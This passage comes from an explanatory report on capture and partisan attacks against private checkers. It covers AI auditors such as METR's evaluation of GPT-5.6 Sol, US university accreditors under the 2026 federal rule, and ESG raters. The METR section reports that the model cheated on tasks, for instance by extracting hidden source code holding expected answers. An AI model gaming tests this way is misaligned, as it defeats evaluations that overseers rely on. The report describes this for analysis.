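# Political Capture and Partisan Backlash Against AI Auditors and Standards Bodies

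## What auditors and standards bodies do, and what their authority rests on

AI assurance means checking an AI system, or the company that develops it, against stated criteria and reporting the result to others. AI auditors are outside organizations that do the checking, and standards bodies are organizations that write the criteria. Most of them are private. Their readers are business customers, insurers, investors, legislators and the general public, who cannot do the checking themselves. Governments have begun to give some of these private verdicts a legal role. California's SB 813, for example, would have the state designate certain auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs).

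Other fields have long used private checkers. Laboratories test electrical goods, accounting firms audit company accounts, and accrediting agencies review the American universities whose students want federal aid. Money and policy depend on these judgments, so companies, funders and political parties have reasons to want them changed.

### One check from start to finish

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how much AI models can do on their own, published an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26. METR wrote the test, a suite of software tasks that it uses to calculate a model's "time horizon." This is the length of task, measured in the hours a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. OpenAI set the level that would count as dangerous, which is "Critical" capability in AI self-improvement under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy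 on hazardous capabilities.

METR accepts no compensation for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies do supply access and tokens (the units that measure use of a model), which it also uses for its own research and engineering. Donors fund METR, and it has a conflict-of-interest policy. Charging no fee removes the most obvious way for a company to pressure its auditor. METR still depends on companies for access, however, and a developer that disliked one report could decline to cooperate on the next.

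For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final model and a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought (the working it writes out before answering), a setup guide, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. Outside testers often have little time. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which collects the published figures, METR had three weeks with GPT-5 in 2025, and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

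METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same software setup, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure, METR's standard practice, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, and excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of "Critical", based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the company under examination.

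METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. Both sides informally understood that this review was only for confidential material, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the exercise as "robust formal oversight". The report was then made public, but OpenAI still decided what to do about the model.

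The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a bill analysis, describes a statutory audit requirement that the Illinois legislature approved in 2026. Large developers would have to retain an auditor every year. The auditor would report material deviations from the law and its own conflicts of interest, and the state attorney general could obtain the report.

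### Evaluation, audit, certification, accreditation

METR calls its work on GPT-5.6 Sol an evaluation, which is different from a verification or an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyzes the properties of a model or the organization running it. Verification is narrower and means confirming whether one specific claim is true. An audit is a systematic examination of an organization's activities, records and technology, which ends in an assurance that the organization's statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. The proposed audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

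They also grade audits by how much the auditor must take on trust. At the lowest of their four levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and they regard this as the best of current practice. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

Certification adds a formal statement that someone has met a standard, and it usually involves a chain of organizations. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines certification as a third party's attestation about a product, process, system or person, and accreditation as an attestation about the certifier (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018). Anthropic, for example, announced a certificate in January 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and a sister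 body had written the standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organization manages AI. The firm Schellman examined Anthropic and issued the certificate. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) had accredited Schellman, attesting to its competence to certify others. Certifiers often return for "surveillance", a repeat check that keeps the certificate valid. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, passed its first surveillance check under ISO/IEC 42001 in November 2025, a year after it announced its certification.

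A certificate of this sort covers a company's management system, meaning its policies, processes and assigned responsibilities. It is not a finding that any particular model is safe.

### Why private bodies do this work

Governments do some of the testing themselves. Brundage and colleagues credit the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute with finding problems that developers then fixed before release. They argue for private auditors because governments alone may lack the expertise, staff and speed. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017), in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, likewise argue that regulators in general bring in outsiders for their practical capacity, specialized knowledge, independence and standing with the people concerned.

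Auditors also help buyers compare developers. A hospital choosing an AI model cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, because both can make the same claims. The careless one spends less, so without credible checks, the market penalizes developers who pay for safety. Brundage and colleagues call this adverse selection. One audit that many buyers trust is also cheaper than each buyer investigating alone.

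All this assumes competent auditors exist. Four business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, told California legislators that the AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent", with no rules for auditors' professional conduct and no settled audit procedures. The groups were opposing an auditing bill, which gave them a motive to say this, but the committee's analysts reached a similar conclusion. They said the main obstacle to mandatory audits was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards.

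### Where the authority comes from

A private body has no power of its own to compel anyone. People heed it for one or more of three reasons.

Legal recognition means that a government gives the body's verdicts legal effect. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, for example, recognizes private laboratories to certify products for workplace use, and audits those laboratories. Whoever holds the government office that grants recognition can also take it away.

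Buyers and insurers can create demand for audits even where no law requires them. AWS presents its ISO/IEC 42001 certification to customers as a reason to trust its services. Insurers could matter more, since some now exclude AI harms altogether and audits might give them the data to price the risk. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports the hope that customers and insurers will push AI companies into outside audits where governments do not. This is still mostly a forecast, and it comes largely from Miles Brundage, who led the paper *Frontier AI Auditing* and founded an institute to promote these audits.

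The last source of authority is a reputation for accuracy. METR has little else to rely on, so its decision to publish an estimate ranging from 11 hours to over 270 is more sensible than it looks, because an auditor that hides its uncertainty risks losing that reputation.

An organization can keep its official recognition after losing its good reputation. Regulators had written the judgments of credit rating agencies into the rules on how much capital banks must hold. The agencies remained influential even after their ratings failed badly in the financial crisis of 2007–2009.

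### Capture, partisan backlash and delegitimization

A checking body is captured when it comes to serve an interest, such as a company, funder, party or administration, instead of its stated purpose. The credit rating agencies are the standard example. Issuers of mortgage securities paid them for ratings and could switch to another agency, and many securities with top ratings later collapsed.

Partisan backlash is organized opposition by one political party to an auditor or standards body, usually over the values in its criteria. In the early 2020s, Republican officials in many US states campaigned against ratings that score companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors. They argued mainly that these factors should not count in an investment rating.

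A body is delegitimized when it loses authority because people stop accepting its right to judge, whether or not its judgments are accurate. After the energy company Enron collapsed amid fraud in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, lost its other clients, including many whose accounts nobody had questioned.

Capture and political backlash can occur separately. The credit rating agencies did their worst work when few politicians were attacking them. In the early 1990s, companies and senators of both parties attacked the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, for proposing that firms count employee stock options as an expense. A board controlled by those companies would not have proposed it. The presence or absence of political attacks is therefore poor evidence of whether a body has been captured.

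### What an attacker can aim at

Abbott and colleagues describe regulation as a relationship among three parties: a regulator that makes the rules, a target whose behavior the rules are meant to change, and an intermediary between them. An AI auditor is an intermediary. The regulator can be a private body, and one organization can fill two roles. In METR's check of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI was both the target and the regulator, because it had written the rule.

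The model shows several places to apply pressure:

- The rule. An attacker who gets the criteria rewritten can leave the auditor alone, because an honest auditor will then report what the attacker wants.
- The link between regulator and auditor. A government can withdraw recognition, or threaten to.
- The link between auditor and target. Companies that choose and pay their auditors can shop for a lenient one, and companies that control access can refuse it.
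- The accreditor above the auditor. This is less effective where a certifier has several. BSI (2026), a British certifier, holds accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from American, British and Dutch boards.

Capture can run in more than one direction. In the familiar kind, the target dominates the regulator or the auditor. Abbott and colleagues add that auditors can capture regulators, for instance by pressing for rules that increase demand for audits, and that a regulator can capture its auditors. They do not treat this last kind as always harmful, since a firm regulator may prevent companies from capturing auditors. It becomes a danger when the auditor is supposed to be neutral, because the target then has good reason to think the process is rigged. A party that wins an election on a promise to punish biased auditors gains the power to capture them in this way.

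The three-party model describes means of control but explains less about why the public would accept anyone using them. The sociologist Mark Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995) is more useful here. It defines legitimacy as a general perception that an organization's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate by a society's norms and beliefs, and it distinguishes three forms. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, and an attacker can target it by arguing that audits raise prices or eliminate jobs. Moral legitimacy rests on approval of what the organization does, and an attacker can target it by charging that the auditors are pushing an ideology or work for the industry. Cognitive legitimacy rests on people taking the organization so much for granted that hardly anyone considers an alternative. To damage it, an attacker may only need to get people asking why this body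 should be judging at all.

*Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a later review that Suchman co-wrote, sorts organizations into accepted, proper, debated and illegitimate. An "accepted" body is one that nobody has recently thought to evaluate. A "proper" one has passed a deliberate review, and its position is less secure for that reason. AI auditors start out weak by this measure because hardly anyone takes them for granted. Their opponents have much less to overcome than opponents of the laboratories that test kitchen appliances.

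### Criteria and thresholds

Deephouse and colleagues also repeat an older distinction between performance challenges, which allege that an organization is failing at its job, and value challenges, which dispute whether the job is worth doing. An auditor can answer only performance challenges with evidence, so it matters which parts of an audit involve value judgments.

A criterion is what the auditor measures, and a threshold is the level at which the result counts as a failure. METR's time horizon is a factual criterion, the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time. Another laboratory could repeat the test and show that METR was wrong. OpenAI's "Critical" level is a threshold that reflects a value judgment about how much capability for self-improvement is too much to accept without further precautions. Two people could agree on every measurement and still disagree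 about where to set that threshold, depending on how they weigh a possible catastrophe against delay.

The distinction is not perfectly clean. METR had to decide whether cheating counts as failure, and that decision changed its estimate more than twentyfold. Choosing what to measure also involves values. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover addiction to AI alongside cyberattacks and the theft of models, and someone who thinks adults may use chatbots as much as they like could accept every item except addiction. Still, the distinction helps in sorting complaints. People who know about testing should handle objections to how METR scores cheating, but where "Critical" begins is a political question, and technical skill gives neither METR nor OpenAI any special right to settle it.

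## University accreditors

In the United States, private agencies called accreditors judge whether colleges are good enough, and students at an unaccredited college cannot get federal grants or loans. Congress first relied on accreditors in 1952, to keep veterans' education benefits away from sham schools. For decades, few politicians outside the education committees paid much attention to accreditation. Over the past ten years it has become one of the most partisan issues in American education, and in October 2026 the Trump administration finished rewriting the federal rules for it.

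### How a private verdict opens federal aid

A college seeking accreditation writes a study of itself and then hosts a team of reviewers, mostly staff from other colleges. According to NEA, a teachers' union, accreditors check the college's finances and risk of sudden closure, its graduation and loan default rates, its faculty's qualifications, and its policies on matters such as academic freedom. The college can respond to the team's report before the accreditor's commission decides. Colleges fund the accreditor through dues.

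Institutional accreditors judge whole colleges, while programmatic accreditors judge individual programs, such as law or nursing. Programmatic approval often decides whether graduates can enter a profession.

The Secretary of Education decides which accreditors can qualify colleges for federal student aid. An agency applies for recognition, Department staff and an advisory committee review the application, and a senior official either refuses recognition or grants it for up to five years. The U.S. Department of Education's *Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization* (2026), the August draft of the new rule, puts the aid at more than $100 billion a year. Few colleges could survive without that money, so an accreditor that loses recognition is of little use to its members. This gives whoever runs the Department great power over nominally private agencies.

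Congress has tried to limit that power. Since 2008 the Higher Education Act has barred the Secretary from regulating accreditors' standards in areas including faculty, curricula and student achievement. The Secretary may check that an accreditor has standards in these areas and applies them, but may not write the standards.

### ACICS

The first big fight over recognition concerned the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS), which mostly oversaw for-profit colleges and did its job badly. It had accredited campuses of ITT Technical Institute, which closed in 2016, and of Corinthian Colleges, a chain that collapsed in 2015 after regulators accused it of lying about how many graduates found jobs. The Obama administration withdrew recognition from ACICS in December 2016. ACICS sued, and in March 2018 a federal judge sent the decision back to the Education Department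 because it had failed to consider evidence ACICS had submitted.

Betsy DeVos, President Trump's first Education Secretary, restored recognition in full that November, although career staff had found that ACICS failed dozens of federal criteria. In 2020 *USA Today* reported that ACICS had accredited a college in South Dakota where its reporters could find no students or faculty. The Biden administration withdrew recognition again in 2021 and rejected the final appeal in August 2022.

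The complaint against ACICS was about its performance, and the evidence was strong, although the dispute looks partisan because ACICS's recognition changed with the party in power. The Obama administration weakened a good case by failing to consider part of the record. Most of ACICS's 200-odd colleges left after the administration withdrew recognition in 2016, and few returned when DeVos reversed the decision, probably because a college cannot plan around recognition that the next administration may withdraw.

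### Florida and the new state-backed accreditor

The Southern Association of Colleges and Schools Commission on Colleges, which accredited Florida's public universities, got into trouble for asking about state politics. In 2021 it asked about a possible conflict of interest when Florida's education commissioner sought the presidency of Florida State University. Later that year it asked why the University of Florida had stopped three professors from testifying against the state in a voting rights case.

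In April 2022 Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, signed a law that bars public colleges from using the same accreditor for two accreditation cycles in a row. It also lets colleges sue accreditors for retaliation. Compulsory rotation can serve a legitimate purpose. Large European companies, for example, must change audit firms periodically so that the two sides don't get too comfortable with each other. The timing of Florida's law suggests that legislators had other motives as well.

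The Biden administration responded in July 2022 with guidance requiring colleges to show reasonable cause before changing accreditors. Florida sued in 2023, arguing that Congress had unconstitutionally handed private bodies control over federal money. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024.

DeSantis then helped start a competitor, the Commission for Public Higher Education, which he and leaders of six southern public university systems announced in June 2025. It would accredit only public institutions. *College Accreditation Rule Finalized* (Henderson, 2026) reports that systems in Georgia, North Carolina, Texas and other states now say they will switch to it.

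The founders promised a cheaper process focused on results, and it is too early to know whether they will deliver it. The obvious worry is that the university systems created the body that reviews them. Older accreditors also belong to their members, but those members come from many states and include private colleges, so no single governor has much influence over these accreditors. The new commission's founders are all public systems, most of them in Republican-controlled states.

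### The executive order and the diversity standards

Donald Trump had been promising a federal version of this fight since 2023. *Trump proposed a 'secret weapon' to police colleges* (Turner, 2026) recounts a campaign speech that year in which he pledged to use accreditation, the "secret weapon", to reclaim universities from the "radical left".

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14279, *Reforming Accreditation to Strengthen Higher Education*. According to the American Council on Education's *Negotiators Pass Draft Rules to Overhaul College Accreditation* (2026), the order calls for new accreditors, prohibits policies that support diversity, and requires attention to "intellectual diversity". The order also told the Department of Education to look into suspending or ending its recognition of the American Bar Association (ABA) body that accredits law schools.

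AcademicJobs, a recruitment site, says the order's complaint was about the ABA's "diversity quotas". This is misleading, because the ABA standard set no numerical targets. It required law schools to show "by concrete action" a commitment to diversity, including a student body diverse in gender, race and ethnicity. The legal objection still had some force, because the Supreme Court had ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023, and a law school could fairly ask how to show such a commitment without breaking the law.

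The ABA body had already suspended enforcement of the standard in February 2025, two months before the order, and later extended the suspension into 2026. The accreditors of psychology programs and medical schools also suspended or dropped diversity requirements that spring. None of these accreditors had lost recognition. In January 2026, the Texas Supreme Court went further and stopped relying on the ABA to decide which schools' graduates may take the state's bar exam.

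The Department also tried to use accreditors against particular universities. In June 2025 it told the Middle States Commission on Higher Education that Columbia University had violated civil rights law in its handling of harassment of Jewish students, and therefore no longer met Middle States' standards. Middle States issued Columbia a warning within weeks. In July the Department sent a similar notice about Harvard to the New England accreditor. An accreditor should take a finding of illegality seriously whoever reports it, but these findings came from an administration that was negotiating with both universities over their funding and policies, and that could end the accreditors' recognition.

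### From interpretive rule to final rule

The U.S. Department of Education began with the barriers facing new accreditors. Its regulations required an accreditor to have made accreditation decisions for at least two years before applying for recognition. In a February 2026 interpretive rule, the Department called this requirement a primary obstacle to the order's goal of recognizing new agencies. The requirement is hard for a new accreditor to meet, since few colleges want to pay for accreditation that does not yet give them access to federal aid. The Department also awarded nearly $15 million to support emerging accreditors and to help colleges obtain or change accreditation.

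A committee of negotiators met in April and May to work on a fuller rule and reached consensus on May 21. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s College Accreditation Overhaul Moves a Step Forward* (2026), the White House sees accreditation as a tool to make colleges comply with its political priorities. The consensus is some evidence against that account, because the negotiators included representatives of higher education. But the Department chose the negotiators, and they worked from its 164-page plan.

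The Department published its proposal on August 20 and took comments until September 21, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026). It received more than 7,000. *Trump's Accreditation Overhaul Finalized* (Blake, 2026) reports that the Department dealt with them in just over a month and that the White House budget office accepted no meetings about the rule during its eight-day review. The final rule came out on October 29, appeared in the *Federal Register* the next day, and takes effect on July 1, 2027. The Department and the budget office hurried because rules published before November 1 generally take effect the following July, as CHEA (2026), an association that represents colleges on accreditation, had pointed out in May.

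Critics asked for large changes to the August draft and got almost none. *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul* (Spitalniak, 2026) reports that the Department said it made "no substantive changes", and notes that the consensus had bound the Department to much of the text. The draft is therefore a close guide to what accreditors must now do.

### What accreditors must drop

The U.S. Department of Education would stop accreditors from doing several things that they have done or that critics accuse them of doing:

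- They may not have standards that push colleges to break the law, "including by having policies that provide any preferences on the basis of race". A separate paragraph covers unlawful preferences by race, color, national origin or sex in admissions, hiring and contracts.
- They may not review the parts of a public college's governance that state law sets, including the appointment of its directors or officers by elected officials.
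- They may not share staff, offices or budget decisions with a related trade association, or ask for its views on their standards and decisions.
- They may not raise the education required for a profession without clear and convincing evidence that the public benefit exceeds the cost and that no milder measure would do.

The paragraph on governance would restrict the kind of question that started the dispute in Florida. It would also limit accreditors' ability to curb political interference by states, which they have historically done well. Cain, in the American Association of University Professors' *Journal of Academic Freedom*, reviews three cases in which they helped to do so: Mississippi in the 1930s, Georgia in the 1940s and North Carolina in the 1960s. In Georgia, Governor Eugene Talmadge replaced members of the university system's board in 1941 to get rid of educators he accused of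 favoring racial integration. The regional accreditor withdrew accreditation from the state's white public colleges, and Talmadge lost the next election. Under the new rule, an accreditor could probably still object to the firings as a breach of academic freedom but would have trouble objecting to the governor's changes to the board.

### What accreditors must add

The best-known addition requires accreditors to evaluate whether a college has a policy "designed to support, promote, and appropriately prioritize intellectual diversity" among its faculty, along with the free exchange of ideas. The college must also measure what students and faculty think of the range of viewpoints it offers. Colleges with a religious mission are exempt from most of these requirements.

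The draft defines terms as ordinary as "program", but not "intellectual diversity". The term could mean having both conservatives and liberals on the faculty, having rival schools of economics, or merely letting people disagree in class. The draft also doesn't specify what counts as prioritizing it "appropriately". Each accreditor will answer these questions first, and the Department will review the answers when the accreditor next applies to renew its recognition.

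Accreditors must also check that colleges protect academic freedom equally for professors of all viewpoints and have policies against research misconduct. An accreditor must itself be neutral toward viewpoints and ideologies, but only those "unrelated to its accrediting policies or standards". That exception is wide, because an accreditor can write a viewpoint into its standards and then favor it.

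The additions on student outcomes are more concrete. Accreditors must look at completion rates, licensing exam results, employment after graduation, and graduates' earnings compared with the total cost of attending. They must have minimum expectations for these outcomes, but the Department lets them choose the thresholds, as the 2008 law seems to require.

That law may also explain the odd placement of the intellectual diversity requirement, which is in the section on how accreditors apply their standards on faculty rather than the section on what standards they must have. If someone challenges the rule in court, one argument will probably be that the placement makes no difference, and that the Secretary has written a standard Congress prohibited.

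### Easier entry and easier switching

A new accreditor no longer needs two years of experience to apply for recognition by the Department. It can apply once it has legal status, standards, procedures and one application from a college or program. It must accredit at least one college or program before the Department can recognize it, and it loses recognition if after two years no one relies on its approval for federal purposes. The Commission for Public Higher Education is an obvious early beneficiary.

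Colleges will also find it easier to change accreditors. They must still show reasonable cause, but the Secretary will treat the cause as reasonable unless the college is trying to evade the law, avoid oversight, deceive the Department or otherwise undermine the aid programs. The same test applies to a college that wants two accreditors at once. Being on probation with one accreditor does not by itself count against the college.

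Weak colleges might look for lenient accreditors, just as issuers of mortgage securities shopped for ratings (and as developers could shop among competing AI auditors). The U.S. Department of Education says it considered this risk when it loosened the rules in 2019, and that few colleges changed accreditor afterward. This is mildly reassuring, but there were fewer new accreditors to move to in those years, and the Biden administration discouraged moves for part of that time. The main safeguard is the Secretary's power to refuse a switch meant to escape oversight, which depends on how willing a given Secretary is to use it.

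The rule places one useful limit on the Department itself, barring the Secretary from assigning colleges to accreditors or favoring one recognized agency over another.

### The case against the accreditors

Under Secretary of Education Nicholas Kent said that accreditors had acted as "a cartel to protect their interests", in a statement that Blake quotes. Beltramini (2026), writing for the American Council of Trustees and Alumni, a group critical of universities' leadership, calls accreditation a "closed loop" in which six old agencies are the sole gatekeepers to federal aid. "Sole" is an exaggeration, since the Department assumes about 50 recognized agencies in its cost estimates. But the large regional accreditors cover most traditional colleges, and until 2020 each had its own territory, so a college unhappy with its accreditor had no alternative.

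The complaint about outcomes is the best supported. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in 2014 that accreditors were no more likely to sanction colleges with weak student outcomes than colleges with strong ones. Organizations that exist to vouch for educational quality should do better. Democrats made much the same criticism during the ACICS dispute.

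Some programmatic accreditors also seem to be captured by trade groups. *How Will Trump's New Rule Change Programmatic Accreditation?* (Blake, 2026) reports that policy experts largely agree that trade groups have too much influence over certain accreditors, and that this influence makes students spend more time and money on their education. Longer training requirements benefit a profession by keeping competitors out. The experts disagree about whether the new rule will fix this. Separate offices and budgets are easy to verify, but an accreditor staffed by members of a profession may favor that profession's interests without instructions from its trade group.

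Diversity standards are harder to judge because the disagreement is partly about values. Heterodox Academy, an association that promotes open inquiry on campus, compared the 2013 and 2023 handbooks of the WASC Senior College and University Commission (WSCUC), which accredits colleges in California and elsewhere. It found that WSCUC had made its academic freedom expectations weaker and vaguer while giving more prominence to requirements that colleges commit to diversity, equity and inclusion. Many colleges shared that commitment, but a college that didn't risked its students' federal aid by saying so. A private agency with that much power over public money should have a better reason for such a requirement than that most of its members agree with it.

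The Department's claim that accreditors forced colleges into "illegal and discriminatory ideology and practices" goes well beyond this. Requiring a statement of commitment is different from requiring a racial preference, and the ABA standard is the critics' strongest example of anything close to a required preference.

### The case against the rule

Opponents accept some of these criticisms and object mainly to the new federal role. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the faculty requirements may make it easier for the government to influence teaching and to get professors with disfavored views fired. Its argument depends on terms such as "intellectual diversity" being undefined. If the Department can decide that a sociology program lacks intellectual diversity, it has some say in whom the program hires and what they teach.

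The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) objects to how the negotiators described academic freedom. Its preferred definition covers what professors say in public and about how their college is run. The explicit protections in the August draft focus on teaching and research within a professor's subject. They might do little for a professor who lost a job for writing a newspaper column or criticizing the college president. Professors at public colleges would still have First Amendment protection, so the gap matters more at private ones.

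PEN America, a writers' group that defends free expression, warns that accreditors will be unable to act when a college defends its conduct by citing intellectual diversity or state law. The text supports the warning about state law, since nothing in its section on applying standards may require an action that conflicts with a state's laws. If a legislature restricts how professors teach about race, an accreditor will struggle to fault a college for obeying.

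Supporters answer that the public is entitled to something in return for the money. One of the negotiators argues in the conservative outlet Townhall that agencies that control billions in aid should have to protect free inquiry and should not enforce a single worldview. That is a fair reason to stop accreditors from imposing a worldview, but not necessarily a reason for the government to tell them to promote diversity of opinion, which requires someone to judge which opinions are missing.

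The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group that has opposed both campus speech codes and Republican laws restricting teaching, takes a middle position on the rule. FIRE's *The good, the bad, and the vague* concludes that the rule strengthens campus speech protections in some places and "invites trouble in others". FIRE has complained to accreditors about colleges that broke their own promises on free speech, and says its experience lends credence to the charge that accreditors do not enforce their standards. FIRE's *An accreditor tells an institution to do better on academic freedom* describes one exception, in which the Higher Learning Commission put Southwest Baptist University in Missouri on probation, partly because the university had proposed rule changes that would violate the accreditor's academic freedom requirement.

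When the draft came out in August, FIRE's Tyler Coward told the Washington Free Beacon that the group was looking at whether the draft would encourage enforcement of existing protections "without creating new constitutional problems of its own". This seems the right test. Most accreditors had already voluntarily adopted standards on free speech and academic freedom. A rule requiring them to enforce those standards would have dealt with FIRE's complaint without adding a requirement on intellectual diversity.

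### How the accreditors responded

Accreditors have mostly adapted. Cherukuri (2026), in *Columbia’s accreditor to review standards after Department of Education finalizes accreditation rule*, reports that Middle States announced on November 6, a week after the rule was published, that it would review its standards. Another accreditor, the Commission on Colleges and Universities, acted before it had to. Two weeks before the rule was final, it was planning to begin evaluating institutions on "intellectual pluralism" and "intellectual diversity", according to Quinn (2026) in *AAUP Opposes Accreditor’s Intellectual Diversity Proposal*. The AAUP's president objected that colleges should not have to prioritize pluralism "on settled scholarly questions". An accreditor that adopts the new language will have to explain why, for example, a biology department does not need a creationist.

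Maria Toyoda, who heads WSCUC, was more openly critical. She said in an interview that the proposals could disrupt the balance of power in higher education and stifle innovation (Custer, 2026, *ED's Accreditation Reform Could Backfire*).

Few accreditors have resisted, which isn't surprising. An accreditor that refused would put at risk the aid of every college that depends on its accreditation, and those colleges could leave more easily than before. The draft also states that recognition creates no "property interest or entitlement to continued recognition", which may weaken an agency's case if it sues to keep its recognition.

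### Whether the rule takes politics out

Kent says the rule moves accreditors away from ideology and toward student success. This is largely true of the outcome measures. Completion rates and earnings are facts that outsiders can check, and both Democrats and Republicans have wanted accreditors to use them. Some value judgments remain, such as how to treat a good program whose graduates become badly paid social workers, but the rule leaves those to accreditors.

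The ban on unlawful preferences is harder to classify. No accreditor should require a college to break the law, and the ban adds little where courts have ruled clearly. Where they haven't, a lot depends on who decides what is unlawful. Spitalniak describes the rule as barring illegal diversity requirements "as defined by the Trump administration", and a federal judge struck down the Department's 2025 guidance on that subject on procedural grounds. An accreditor that wants its recognition renewed will probably follow the Department's reading without waiting for the courts.

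The rule's intellectual diversity requirement replaces one political criterion with another. Like the old diversity standards, it requires a college to show commitment to a value that one party favors and the other distrusts, without specifying how much commitment is enough. A defender could reply that open debate is closer to the purpose of a university than demographic diversity is, and that the rule requires only a policy and some survey questions. Both points have merit, and the requirement may do little harm if the Department enforces it lightly.

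The new criterion, however, applies more widely. Private accreditors wrote the old standards and could drop them, as several did in 2025. The government has made the new one a condition of recognition, so every accreditor of whole colleges must apply it, and a secular college cannot avoid it by switching accreditors.

Negus (2026), in *Rewriting the Rules of Accreditation*, supports the legal principles behind the rule but warns that its changes could set "dangerous precedents" if Democratic administrations respond in kind. A Democratic Secretary would need a new rulemaking to replace intellectual diversity with racial equity. This one took about nine months from the Department's announcement of the committee to the final text.

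## ESG ratings and proxy advisers

Unlike accreditors, ESG raters and proxy advisers do not need federal recognition to stay in business. They sell opinions to investors, who are free to ignore them. Republican officials have therefore used other tools, including consumer fraud investigations, subpoenas, disclosure laws and a state boycott of financial firms that shun oil and gas. The raters and advisers have won several important court cases, but they have given up much of what their critics disliked.

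### What the firms sell

An ESG rating scores a company on environmental, social and governance matters, such as its emissions, its treatment of workers and the independence of its board. MSCI, one of the largest raters, tries to measure how well a company manages ESG risks to its own profits, compared with others in its industry. Other raters try to measure the company's effect on the world. A coal company with a good plan for surviving carbon taxes could do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Someone who puts retirement savings into an "ESG" fund may not know which measure the fund uses.

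Investors pay for most ESG ratings by subscription. This avoids the main conflict of interest in credit ratings, where the borrower pays, but other conflicts remain. Some raters also sell services to the companies they rate, and some license indexes built on their own ratings, so they earn more when more money goes into ESG funds. Fund managers use the ratings to exclude companies, to decide how much of each stock to hold, and to report to their own clients.

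Proxy advisers tell investors how to vote at shareholder meetings, on matters such as directors, executive pay and proposals from other shareholders. A pension fund may own stock in thousands of companies, most of which meet in the same few weeks of spring, and few funds have the staff to study every vote. Demand for advice also rose because of a 2003 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule that required investment advisers to vote their clients' shares in the clients' interest. Following an outside firm's recommendations became an easy way to show they were doing so. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, now dominate the business.

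### How far the raters disagree

In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared the ESG ratings of six prominent agencies. The average correlation between two raters was about 0.54, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. The correlation between credit ratings from Moody's and S&P is above 0.9.

The researchers sorted the raters' indicators into common categories and split the disagreement into three parts: which categories a rater includes (scope), how it scores a company within a category (measurement), and how much each category counts toward the total (weight).

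Suppose that a fund buys only companies scoring at least 60 out of 100, and two raters assess the same maker of electric cars:

| Category | Rater A's score | Rater A's weight | Rater B's score | Rater B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 80 | 50% | 80 | 25% |
| Treatment of workers | 60 | 50% | 20 | 35% |
| Product safety | not covered | 0% | 20 | 40% |
| **Total** | **70** | | **35** | |

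The carmaker passes with Rater A and fails with Rater B, although they agree about its emissions. To see why, change A's method into B's one step at a time. Rater A judges the treatment of workers by staff turnover, which is moderate, while B counts workers' lawsuits, of which there are many. Replacing A's 60 with B's 20 lowers the total from 70 to 50, so measurement accounts for 20 points, which is already enough to fail the company. Adding product safety at a weight of 40%, with the other categories at 30% each, lowers the total to 38, so scope accounts for 12 points. Moving five percentage points of weight from emissions to workers removes the last 3. (Taking the steps in another order would change the split somewhat.)

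Berg and colleagues attribute 56% of the divergence between ESG ratings to measurement, 38% to scope and 6% to weight. They also found a "rater effect", in which a rater's overall view of a company influences the scores it gives that company in particular categories. This looks like ordinary bias, as when a teacher grades a favorite student's essay generously.

These results complicate the political argument. Republican critics objected mainly to the values in the criteria, which affect scope and weight, but more than half of the disagreement comes from measurement, where better data would help. However, a study of disagreement cannot detect values that all the raters share. Officials in Texas disliked the belief that a company's emissions should count, but if all six raters hold it, it adds nothing to the divergence.

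Better data would not end the disagreement either. Berg (2025), in a later summary also called *Aggregate Confusion*, points out that ESG ratings, unlike credit ratings, have no single measurable outcome. If a borrower with a top credit rating defaults, everyone can see the rater's mistake. No comparable event would prove that a company deserved a particular ESG score.

### Tesla, S&P and Morningstar

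In May 2022 S&P Dow Jones Indices dropped Tesla from its S&P 500 ESG Index but kept ExxonMobil. The index ranked companies within their industry group and excluded the bottom quarter. Tesla's score had barely changed, but other carmakers had improved. S&P also cited Tesla's lack of a published low-carbon strategy, claims of racial discrimination at its California factory, and its handling of a federal investigation into crashes involving its driver-assistance software. Elon Musk responded by calling ESG a "scam".

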